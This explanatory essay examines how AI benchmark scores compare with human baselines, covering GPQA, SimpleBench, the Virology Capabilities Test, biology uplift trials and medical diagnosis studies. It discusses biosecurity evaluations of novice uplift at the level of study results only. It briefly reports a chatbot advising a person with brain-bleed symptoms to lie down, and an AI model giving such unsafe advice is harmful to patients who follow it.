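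Faulty tasks can also greatly shorten the 80% horizon. On Opus 4.6's curve, that horizon is about 71 minutes. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the model must pass 94% of the sound ones to pass 80% overall, since 0.8 / 0.85 = 0.94. According to the formula, it reaches that rate only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes. The 80% horizon therefore falls to about a tenth of its former value, although the model's success on sound tasks has not changed.

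This matters for one of the strongest criticisms of the METR trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of 80% horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. The projection for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data (an implied 12 minutes or so) and 177 times the estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared projections and internal data for the same models, the gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times.

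Real research tasks are messier than METR's, and METR's own findings would suggest a gap in this direction. The size of the gap is much less certain. Naam based the projections on another index of AI capability, which he converted into horizons, rather than on METR's tests. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible as described, an objection Naam responds to in an addendum. If 15% were impossible, that alone could account for a factor of ten on a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, but not for the full factor of 33.

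### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a test to measure consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 very easy questions in text and images, unlike the graduate-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

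The team started with social media posts showing mistakes by leading models, sorted the mistakes by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. The team then expanded each question it used into a family of four closely related questions.

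Kelly and colleagues report both pass@4, which requires at least one correct answer in four attempts, and the stricter pass^4, which is based on a measure from τ-bench and requires all four to be correct. They apply both to whole families of related questions, so pass^4 measures whether a model succeeds consistently across repeated runs and across the questions in a family.

The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% of questions correctly in a single attempt. All five scored 100% on the lenient family measure but between 80.5% and 92.4% on the strict one, with an average of 85.8%. The gap between the two measures was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

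A measure that requires every answer to be right turns small error rates into large ones. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. A company that uses a model for a 20-step process will care about the 54% figure, unless something catches the mistakes along the way.

People would not score 100% on such a test either. METR mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, a person would get four answers in a row right about 96% of the time. No model did that well on the strict family measure, but the comparison is rough because the research concerned other tasks.

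The team kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the results don't show how often models fail on simple questions in general, which is presumably less often. Errors in the answer key also matter more than usual, because one wrong key spoils the strict score for a whole family of questions. If 11 of the 544 questions (2%) were faulty and each belonged to a different family, a model that answered every question correctly would score no more than 92%. The top models' perfect scores on the lenient measure suggest that there are few faulty questions, if any.

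## Experts on written science questions: GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test

AI companies often say that their models have reached or passed "PhD level" in science. The claim usually comes from scores on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a multiple-choice test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Unlike most of the tests described so far, GPQA and the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test had expert baselines from the start. On the virology test, leading models outscore virologists in their own specialities. A randomised trial has since tested whether such models help beginners in a laboratory.

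### Writing and checking GPQA's questions

GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in each field wrote them. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question, and the writer could revise it after the first expert's comments. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted access to the web. Writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong, which gave them a reason to avoid questions that a web search could answer.

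Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of test results, includes a physics question about two quantum states that last for a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. The test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a slightly blurred energy, and the blur is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. Anyone who knows the principle can answer within a minute, but an outsider may search for half an hour without learning which principle applies.

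*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, while outsiders scored 34% after spending an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. Blind guessing would give 25%. If both groups either knew an answer or guessed, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The experts' score rises to 74% when clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards are discounted.

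### Three expert baselines for the same 198 questions

Most GPQA scores that companies publish are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of the three outsiders did. This is sensible quality control, because if two independent experts choose the answer the writer intended, that answer is probably correct. But the answers used to select the questions also count towards the human score on the subset, which distorts that score.

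The distortion is easiest to see in the outsiders' scores. If they have a 34% chance of answering each question correctly, then on the questions that at most one of three gets right, their average score is 20%, which is worse than guessing. The score drops only because the rule removes questions on which they did well.

For experts, the rule has the opposite effect and can raise scores. Suppose 90% of experts get each question in one half of a set right, and 40% get each question in the other half right, for an average of 65%. Both validators would answer correctly on 81% of the first half and 16% of the second. Their own score on the surviving questions is 100%, because only questions they both got right are kept. A fresh group of experts would score about 82%, because most of the surviving questions are from the easier half. If all the questions had been equally hard, the fresh group would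 still score 65%. Measuring the expert baseline for Diamond therefore requires testing new experts, because nobody can calculate it from the validators' answers.

Three different figures circulate as the expert baseline for GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 65% beside its Diamond scores, although that is the experts' score on the wider set of questions. LabIndex, a reference site on AI benchmarks, gives 81.3% for the experts who validated the Diamond questions. That figure is apparently below 100% because the makers also accepted questions that one expert answered wrongly but later recognised the mistake. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, the documentation for a public testing tool, gives 69.7% and attributes it to the original paper, but the number matches a figure from OpenAI, which recruited new PhD holders to answer the Diamond questions for the launch of its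 o1 model in 2024. If that is the source, 69.7% is the best baseline of the three, because those experts had no part in choosing the questions.

The choice of baseline once determined whether a model could be said to exceed PhD level. Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%, which is above two of these baselines and well below the third, 81.3%. The choice matters less now, since 65 of the 138 model configurations that Vals AI lists score above all three.

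### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. By 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Vals AI list with 95.45%, having answered 189 of the 198 questions correctly. Artificial Analysis has since measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The top 11 models on the Vals AI list are within five questions of one another. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Epoch AI called it "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

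Even on a test this simple, the conditions affect the score. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% when the UK government ran the test and 86.6% when Vals AI did. Both runs used the same questions, so the most likely reason for the gap is a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Depending on which result they saw, readers could conclude that GPT-5.1 was level with PhD experts or more than 20 points ahead of them.

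Estimates of how many Diamond questions are faulty vary widely. LabIndex cites an analysis by Epoch AI that put the share at about 8%, or 16 questions. GPT-6 Astra got only about seven questions wrong, so if the estimate is right, it must have matched the answer key on at least eight of the 16 faulty ones. Blind guessing would have matched about four. A model could beat chance without memorising the key, because an ambiguous question often has an answer that the writer obviously intended.

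In a statistical audit, Land and Bikel flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions they analysed (3.6%). They suspect these are false alarms, in which strong models chose wrong options designed to tempt non-experts, but they did not have specialists check the answer keys.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), by an independent researcher, claims a much higher figure: at least 26% of the Diamond questions are defective. That would be about 51 questions, and GPT-6 Astra must have given the answer in the key for at least 44 of them. Unless the model had learned the key, most of the 51 can't be wrongly keyed, though they could still be badly worded. The audit's reliability is doubtful because it relied heavily on AI models as judges and its summary gives two different lower limits for the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam (47% and 58%).

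### What "above PhD level" means

The comparison is strong in some respects. Each expert answered questions in their own field, so a model that beats their average is outscoring specialists in all three subjects, which no single person could do. The outsiders' score of 34% also shows that the questions require knowledge that an intelligent person with a search engine can't quickly pick up.

But 65% or 69.7% is an average over individuals, each working alone. A PhD makes someone an expert in a narrow area, and a question from elsewhere in their field may be nearly as unfamiliar to them as to an outsider. A model that beats the average may still do worse than the specialist a laboratory would consult about that question. The test also leaves out the research for which universities award PhDs. PhD candidates must find a question worth answering and work out the answer themselves, whereas the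 test supplies both the question and four possible answers. *TheoPhysEval*, which does ask for new research calculations, still found that agents were poor at choosing problems.

"Above PhD level" means that a model answers short multiple-choice science questions correctly more often than a typical specialist does. That may be nearly all that matters to a student who wants a textbook problem explained. Epoch AI's article argues that new reasoning tests should give up at least one feature of GPQA: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or questions within the reach of human experts. It suggests entering AI work in contests where people already judge one another, such as a conference's best-paper award. The judges would not need an answer key, and the human competitors would provide the baseline.

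### What a usable human baseline has to report

GPQA's baseline is better than most. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance. Recurring faults were small or conveniently recruited samples, instructions or tools that differed between people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. The review includes a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, which covers who the people were and how they were recruited, what instructions and tools they had, and how certain the result is.

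Narrower checks have found the same gaps. *HumanVQA* audited image tests and found that, of the 49 reports with a human baseline, two gave no score for it and only one stated the resolution of the screen people used. Leaving out the resolution is a basic omission, since someone may fail a question about a small detail only because the picture was too coarse.

For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to report every difference between the human test and the AI test, and to explain why if there is no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against this standard. Companies use these reports to explain whether a model is safe to release. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were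 missing from all three.

### A baseline from nine people

SimpleBench shows how much a small sample can matter. It has 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about everyday physical and social situations, including trick questions. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a human baseline of 83.7%, from nine people, and a top model score of 81.9%, from Claude Fable. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% in September and that each of the nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions. On these figures, AI passed the human baseline in 2026.

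The 83.7% baseline is too imprecise to settle the question. It comes from nine people answering 25 questions each, or 225 answers. If these were independent draws with an 83.7% chance of success, the standard error would be √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225), or about 2.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 79% to 89%.

That is too narrow, because some people are better at such questions than others, and nine people are a small sample. It is better to treat each person's score as one observation. Luck alone would give scores on 25 questions a standard deviation of 7.4 points. If people's true abilities also have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a guess, the total standard deviation is about 11 points, and the standard error is 11 / √9 = 3.7 points. With nine observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.3 instead of the usual 2, so the interval extends 8.5 points either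 way, from about 75% to 92%.

Both models' scores are inside that interval, so the data don't show that people outperformed Claude Fable or that Fable 5.1 outperformed people. Narrowing the margin of error to 3 points would take more than 50 participants, which is a reasonable number for a test that ranks products from some of the world's richest companies.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the standard prompt tells a model that it always picks the most realistic answer, a useful hint on a test full of trick questions. For a fair baseline, people would need the same hint. Epoch AI calls the 83.7% figure provisional. It also doubts that such trick questions matter much in practice, because a model that falls for one may notice its mistake during a longer task.

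### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure practical know-how by testing whether a model can work out why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists wrote the questions, many of which include images, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each expert in the human baseline answered questions that matched their speciality. This avoids one weakness of GPQA's baseline, where "the same field" could mean all of chemistry.

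The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts, even within their own areas. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

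It is odd for specialists to get nearly four in five questions wrong in their own speciality. Much of the explanation is the scoring. Each question presents between 4 and 10 statements, and a person or model must identify every correct one without including any that is wrong. A single slip means no credit. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of getting a question with *k* statements right is *q*ᵏ. The table works backwards from the published scores to *q*:

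| Statements per question | Accuracy per statement for a 22.1% score (experts) | Accuracy per statement for a 43.8% score (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 81% |
| 7 | 81% | 89% |
| 10 | 86% | 92% |

On a question with seven statements, the experts' score of 22% is what one would expect from people who judge each statement correctly about 81% of the time. The model's lead is real, but doubling the experts' score takes only a rise from 81% to 89% in accuracy per statement. These figures are only a guide, because judgements about statements in the same question are probably not independent. Even so, it would be badly wrong to treat 22% as the share of virology that experts know.

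Other factors may also have lowered the experts' scores. The questions are meant to be hard, and a virologist's speciality may be narrower than the categories the test makers used to match experts with questions. In a laboratory, a virologist with a failed experiment would ask a colleague or run another test, and would usually have days rather than half an hour. Banning help from colleagues makes the comparison between one person and one model cleaner, but it also removes the main way experts fill gaps in one another's knowledge.

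Virologists may also dispute the answer key. Specialists reviewed the questions, but experts may still disagree about which of several remedies for a failed experiment is reasonable. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies errors in the key. If the key is wrong about 3% of statements, 19% of seven-statement questions contain at least one wrong entry, and an expert who is right about everything would score 81%. Errors at that rate could explain only a small part of the gap between 22% and 100%. A second panel of virologists could help measure that part by discussing the key with unlimited time and reporting how many of the intended answers they accept.

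### Expert comparisons in safety decisions

Developers use tests like this to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology, because the need for expertise has been one of the main barriers to misuse. A developer can argue that a model offers little to someone who would otherwise need a virologist, but only while the model scores below trained virologists.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the model Beam among the highest scorers on VCT and gives an expert average of 21.1%. Beam's result and the expert average are both for the text-only questions, because the developer left out the 172 of 279 questions that need an image. The report warns that the result may not hold for the complete test, and that VCT measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

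In addition to written tests of the model alone, Anthropic ran trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 in which novices planned a task with or without AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, those with AI had a notable advantage, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Such trials are closer to the real concern because they test a person and a model together, but Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

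### Novices with AI on paper

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran a larger study of the same kind. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to biology, did longer computer tasks, usually one each. Those with AI could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

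The novices scored much higher with AI. On VCT, they scored 5.1% without it and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for the experts. On a second test of troubleshooting, they scored 10.4% without it and 41.3% with it, compared with 31.0% for the experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

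With AI, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times what it was. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The written results come from only ten people, who received an hourly wage and no reward for doing well. A few of them also found some of the public questions posted online in full.

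Two details suggest that the novices were mainly passing on the models' answers. On most tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices using it, by 49.2% to 25.3% on the molecular biology test. And when both groups received the research paper on which one long task was based, the group with AI lost its advantage, scoring 53.4% against 58.2% for the group without. Finding the right source was probably the hard part of that task, and the organisers had done it for them. The task also had problems, because the organisers accidentally left a section out of the instructions and some models refused to help.

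This shows that a beginner with AI can give better written answers than a specialist without it, but it all took place on a computer, and nobody had to carry out an experiment successfully.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation, tested that directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They worked alone on five tasks that together model a workflow of concern to biosecurity specialists, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it.

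The team randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned, so that the groups would differ only in their access to it. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. At first these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and the team added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the trial. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks.

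Almost nobody completed them. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. It is a mistake to read this as proof that AI doesn't help. The trial was designed for much higher success rates, as the table shows:

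| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Still, specialists who had seen the benchmark scores forecast that AI would more than double the success rate, and the trial showed no effect that large.

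The other results suggest a modest benefit. More people succeeded with AI in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates in that task were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This is the only comparison of success rates to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The team used a one-sided test and made several comparisons, so the result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

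Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is the best evidence in the trial that AI was useful, because it includes the progress of people who never finished. But the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

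### Why better answers may not produce better experiments

The two studies used much the same generation of models. AI raised novices' VCT scores fivefold, but it raised success in the laboratory by perhaps 40%, and possibly not at all. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks were different, but it is about the closest thing available to a test of whether written biology scores predict laboratory performance.

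Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas a novice with a failing experiment may not know which details matter and may describe the problem badly. A novice also can't tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one, and the models did give plausible wrong answers. In one task that required participants to choose the right materials, those with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right materials.

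The other explanation is that people used the models poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture. However, people who used AI more did no better in cell culture than those who used it less, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped, though training in how to use it might have.

Manual skill probably matters too. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

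### Written scores as an early warning

One reason to act on written scores is that they are available quickly. A developer can run VCT on a new model in a day, whereas the trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, when newer models had replaced those it tested. A written test is also more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous model. A model that can't troubleshoot an experiment on paper is unlikely to guide a beginner through one, so a low score is some reassurance, provided that the developer has made a serious effort to get the model's best performance. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary safeguards, but missing a dangerous model could do much more harm.

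The trial's null result also gives little reassurance. Hong and colleagues say it should not be used to estimate the worst case. It tested beginners with four hours of training, and models improve faster than researchers can run trials. Someone with more laboratory experience, or with software that breaks the work into steps, might get much more out of the same model.

However, the expert average of 22% on VCT is now of little use as a warning threshold, because models had already passed it in early 2025. A developer that reports another model above it has learned very little about whether this model is more dangerous than the last. Treating the score as a measure of practical ability can also do harm. A government may restrict tools that mainly help legitimate researchers, or a laboratory may trust a model's advice because it "outperforms virologists", when the people who follow the advice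 can't tell where it goes wrong.

The two positions are compatible if the written score only decides when to run a more realistic test, but that test needs many participants. At the Active Site trial's success rates, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% probability would take roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. Measuring how far each person gets would require far fewer people, because even those who fail contribute information. It would also give developers an earlier sign of change, since a better model is likely to help beginners get past the first few steps well before many of them complete the whole workflow.

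## Doctors as the baseline and patients as the users: tests of medical AI

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but each exam question gives the relevant facts about a patient and a list of possible answers, which a doctor in a clinic doesn't start with. Two recent studies went beyond exams. In one, by Microsoft, an AI system scored far higher than doctors on simulated cases. In the other, led from Oxford, members of the public did no better with chatbots than without them.

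### Published cases as stepwise simulations

The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes reports on patients whose illnesses puzzled their doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents SDBench, a test built from 304 of these reports. A doctor or an AI system first reads two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a final diagnosis. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, breathing trouble and shadows on a lung scan.

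A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full report and answers the requests. It reveals a test result only if the solver orders that test, and it refuses vague requests. Solvers often ordered tests that the original doctors never ran. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but this hinted to solvers that they were on the wrong track. The team then had it invent results that fit the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possible problems but agreed that none of them gave away the diagnosis.

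The early steps of a case should be tested separately because models do worse on them than on the final diagnosis. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but that the models were poor at listing the possibilities beforehand. Lead author Arya Rao says in the hospital group's announcement that the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case".

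Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, spent $3,431 on a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

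Most of MAI-DxO's lead over doctors came from the underlying model, o3. Over all 304 cases, the panel raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, though it cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735. A version that ran several panels and combined their conclusions reached 85.5%.

### Grading and costs

Two doctors may describe the same illness in different words, so Nori and colleagues had an AI judge, also running on o3, score each answer from 1 to 5 instead of requiring an exact match with the published diagnosis. A score of 4 or more counted as correct. An answer that missed a minor detail could still score 4 if the patient's treatment would have stayed much the same. Microsoft's own doctors graded 112 of the answers and disagreed with the judge's pass or fail on five. They thought the judge was too strict on four of those. Grading errors this rare can't explain a 60-point gap between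 doctors and AI.

To estimate costs, the team charged $300 for each visit to a doctor, during which the solver could ask any number of questions before ordering a test, which ended the visit. A language model matched each test to a standard billing code, and the price came from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. These totals leave out the risk, discomfort and delay of testing for patients. Microsoft's claim that MAI-DxO is cheaper than doctors therefore covers only prices in one country.

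### How the doctors' score rose from 20% to 47%

For the 2025 preprint, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain attempted the 56 newest cases. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years of experience. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that MAI-DxO's success rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians. This compares MAI-DxO's score on all 304 cases with the doctors' score on 56, but the AI systems did slightly better on those 56, so the difference in cases did not favour them. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the AI systems' results on them.

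The doctors worked under unusual conditions. The team barred them from using search engines, other online sources and AI, because the cases are published online and a search might have turned up the answer. The ban also removed the references that doctors use every day. The doctors had no time limit, but each completed 36 cases at an average of 12 minutes per case, or about seven hours of text chat about hard-to-diagnose illnesses.

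In October 2026 Microsoft published new results in *Science*, with doctors working under better conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22% on the hard cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online references. They scored 47% on a separate set of more typical cases from emergency departments.

| Cases and conditions | Doctors | MAI-DxO | MAI-DxO's score as a multiple of the doctors' |
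|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, no references (2025) | 19.9% | 85.5% | 4.3 |
| Very hard cases, no references (2026) | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| Very hard cases, with references (2026) | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Typical emergency cases (2026) | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

MAI-DxO's score varies by less than six points in this table, but the ratio of its score to the doctors' falls from more than four to less than two, almost entirely because the doctors' score rises. Access to references alone raised their score by 14 points.

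Doctors scored much higher still in *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, where experts correctly diagnosed 92% of a set of emergency department cases and three versions of ChatGPT scored between 97% and 99%. The doctors, cases and grading all differed from Microsoft's, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the 45-point difference. A doctors' score quoted without these details could be anything from 20% to 92%.

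SDBench also can't show how often MAI-DxO would suspect a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one, because none of its 304 hard cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint. Suppose one in 200 patients at a clinic has a rare disease, and a system detects 83% of them but wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly identify about four people with the disease and raise about 50 false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and do not know whether the results extend to everyday illness.

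### Generalists working alone

The 36% is the score of one person doing a job that a hospital would usually divide among several. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer, for example, refers the patient to a cancer specialist, who orders further tests and makes the diagnosis. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) mentions the lack of specialists working together as an important limitation of the results.

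Nori and colleagues had already raised this point in the preprint, but they draw a different lesson from it. They argue that doctors specialise because no one can master all of medicine, whereas a leading model has the breadth of a generalist and much of the depth of many specialists. They think it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to solve the full range of these cases, and they leave open whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or whole hospital teams. They also argue that the results matter for remote and poorly equipped places, which may have no specialist to call.

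The right comparison depends on who would otherwise make the diagnosis. For a rural clinic with one doctor, a generalist with reference books is a fair baseline, and MAI-DxO's 47-point lead on hard cases is impressive. A teaching hospital needs to know how the system compares with its own specialists when they consult one another, which Microsoft did not test. Giving the hospital teams a score of 100% would be circular, because the answer key is the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached and the journal picks cases with a known diagnosis. The GPQA validators' scores have a similar problem, since questions were selected because the validators had answered them correctly.

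Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who examine the same patients independently. Real patients may forget a symptom or not think it worth mentioning, a difficulty that SDBench leaves out because its Gatekeeper answers every question accurately and in clinical language.

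### The public with a chatbot

A randomised trial had already shown how much that difficulty can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain to work through medical scenarios as if they were the patient at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right, from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might be relevant to each scenario.

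The team randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant did up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind the choice. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

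When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these users but had significantly better odds of naming a relevant condition, 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

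Errors on the two tasks had partly different causes. Someone who copied the model's advice on where to seek care would have been wrong 44% of the time, so the quality of the models' advice was a serious limit. The models almost always named a relevant condition, so errors on that task came almost entirely from the conversations between users and models.

### Where people and chatbots lost the information

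The transcripts show that the rate of identifying a relevant condition dropped twice, by similar amounts. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants' final answers included one in no more than 34.5% of cases.

The first loss came partly from what people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency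 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Part of the drop from 95% to 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it listed any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to be counted as correct. Models tend to write longer lists than people. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, models gave between 4.4 and 5.6 possible diagnoses per case on average, while 22 experienced gastroenterologists gave 1.4. The comparison with the control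 group avoids this problem because both groups were people writing short lists.

The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 to take part. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. Skilled users can have the same trouble. In earlier experiments the study cites, radiologists and other doctors gained little or nothing from AI assistance and did worse than the AI alone, as did most of the novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues.

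### Why exams and simulated patients were poor guides

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the trial's results. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on a condition with its users' success in the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

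A MedQA question lists the relevant symptoms in medical terms and offers a few possible answers. The model then has to recognise the condition, which the models in the trial could do 95% of the time. The exam doesn't test whether a model can get the facts from a worried person or explain which of its suggestions to take seriously. The participants went wrong at these steps, which makes the trial's result less surprising.

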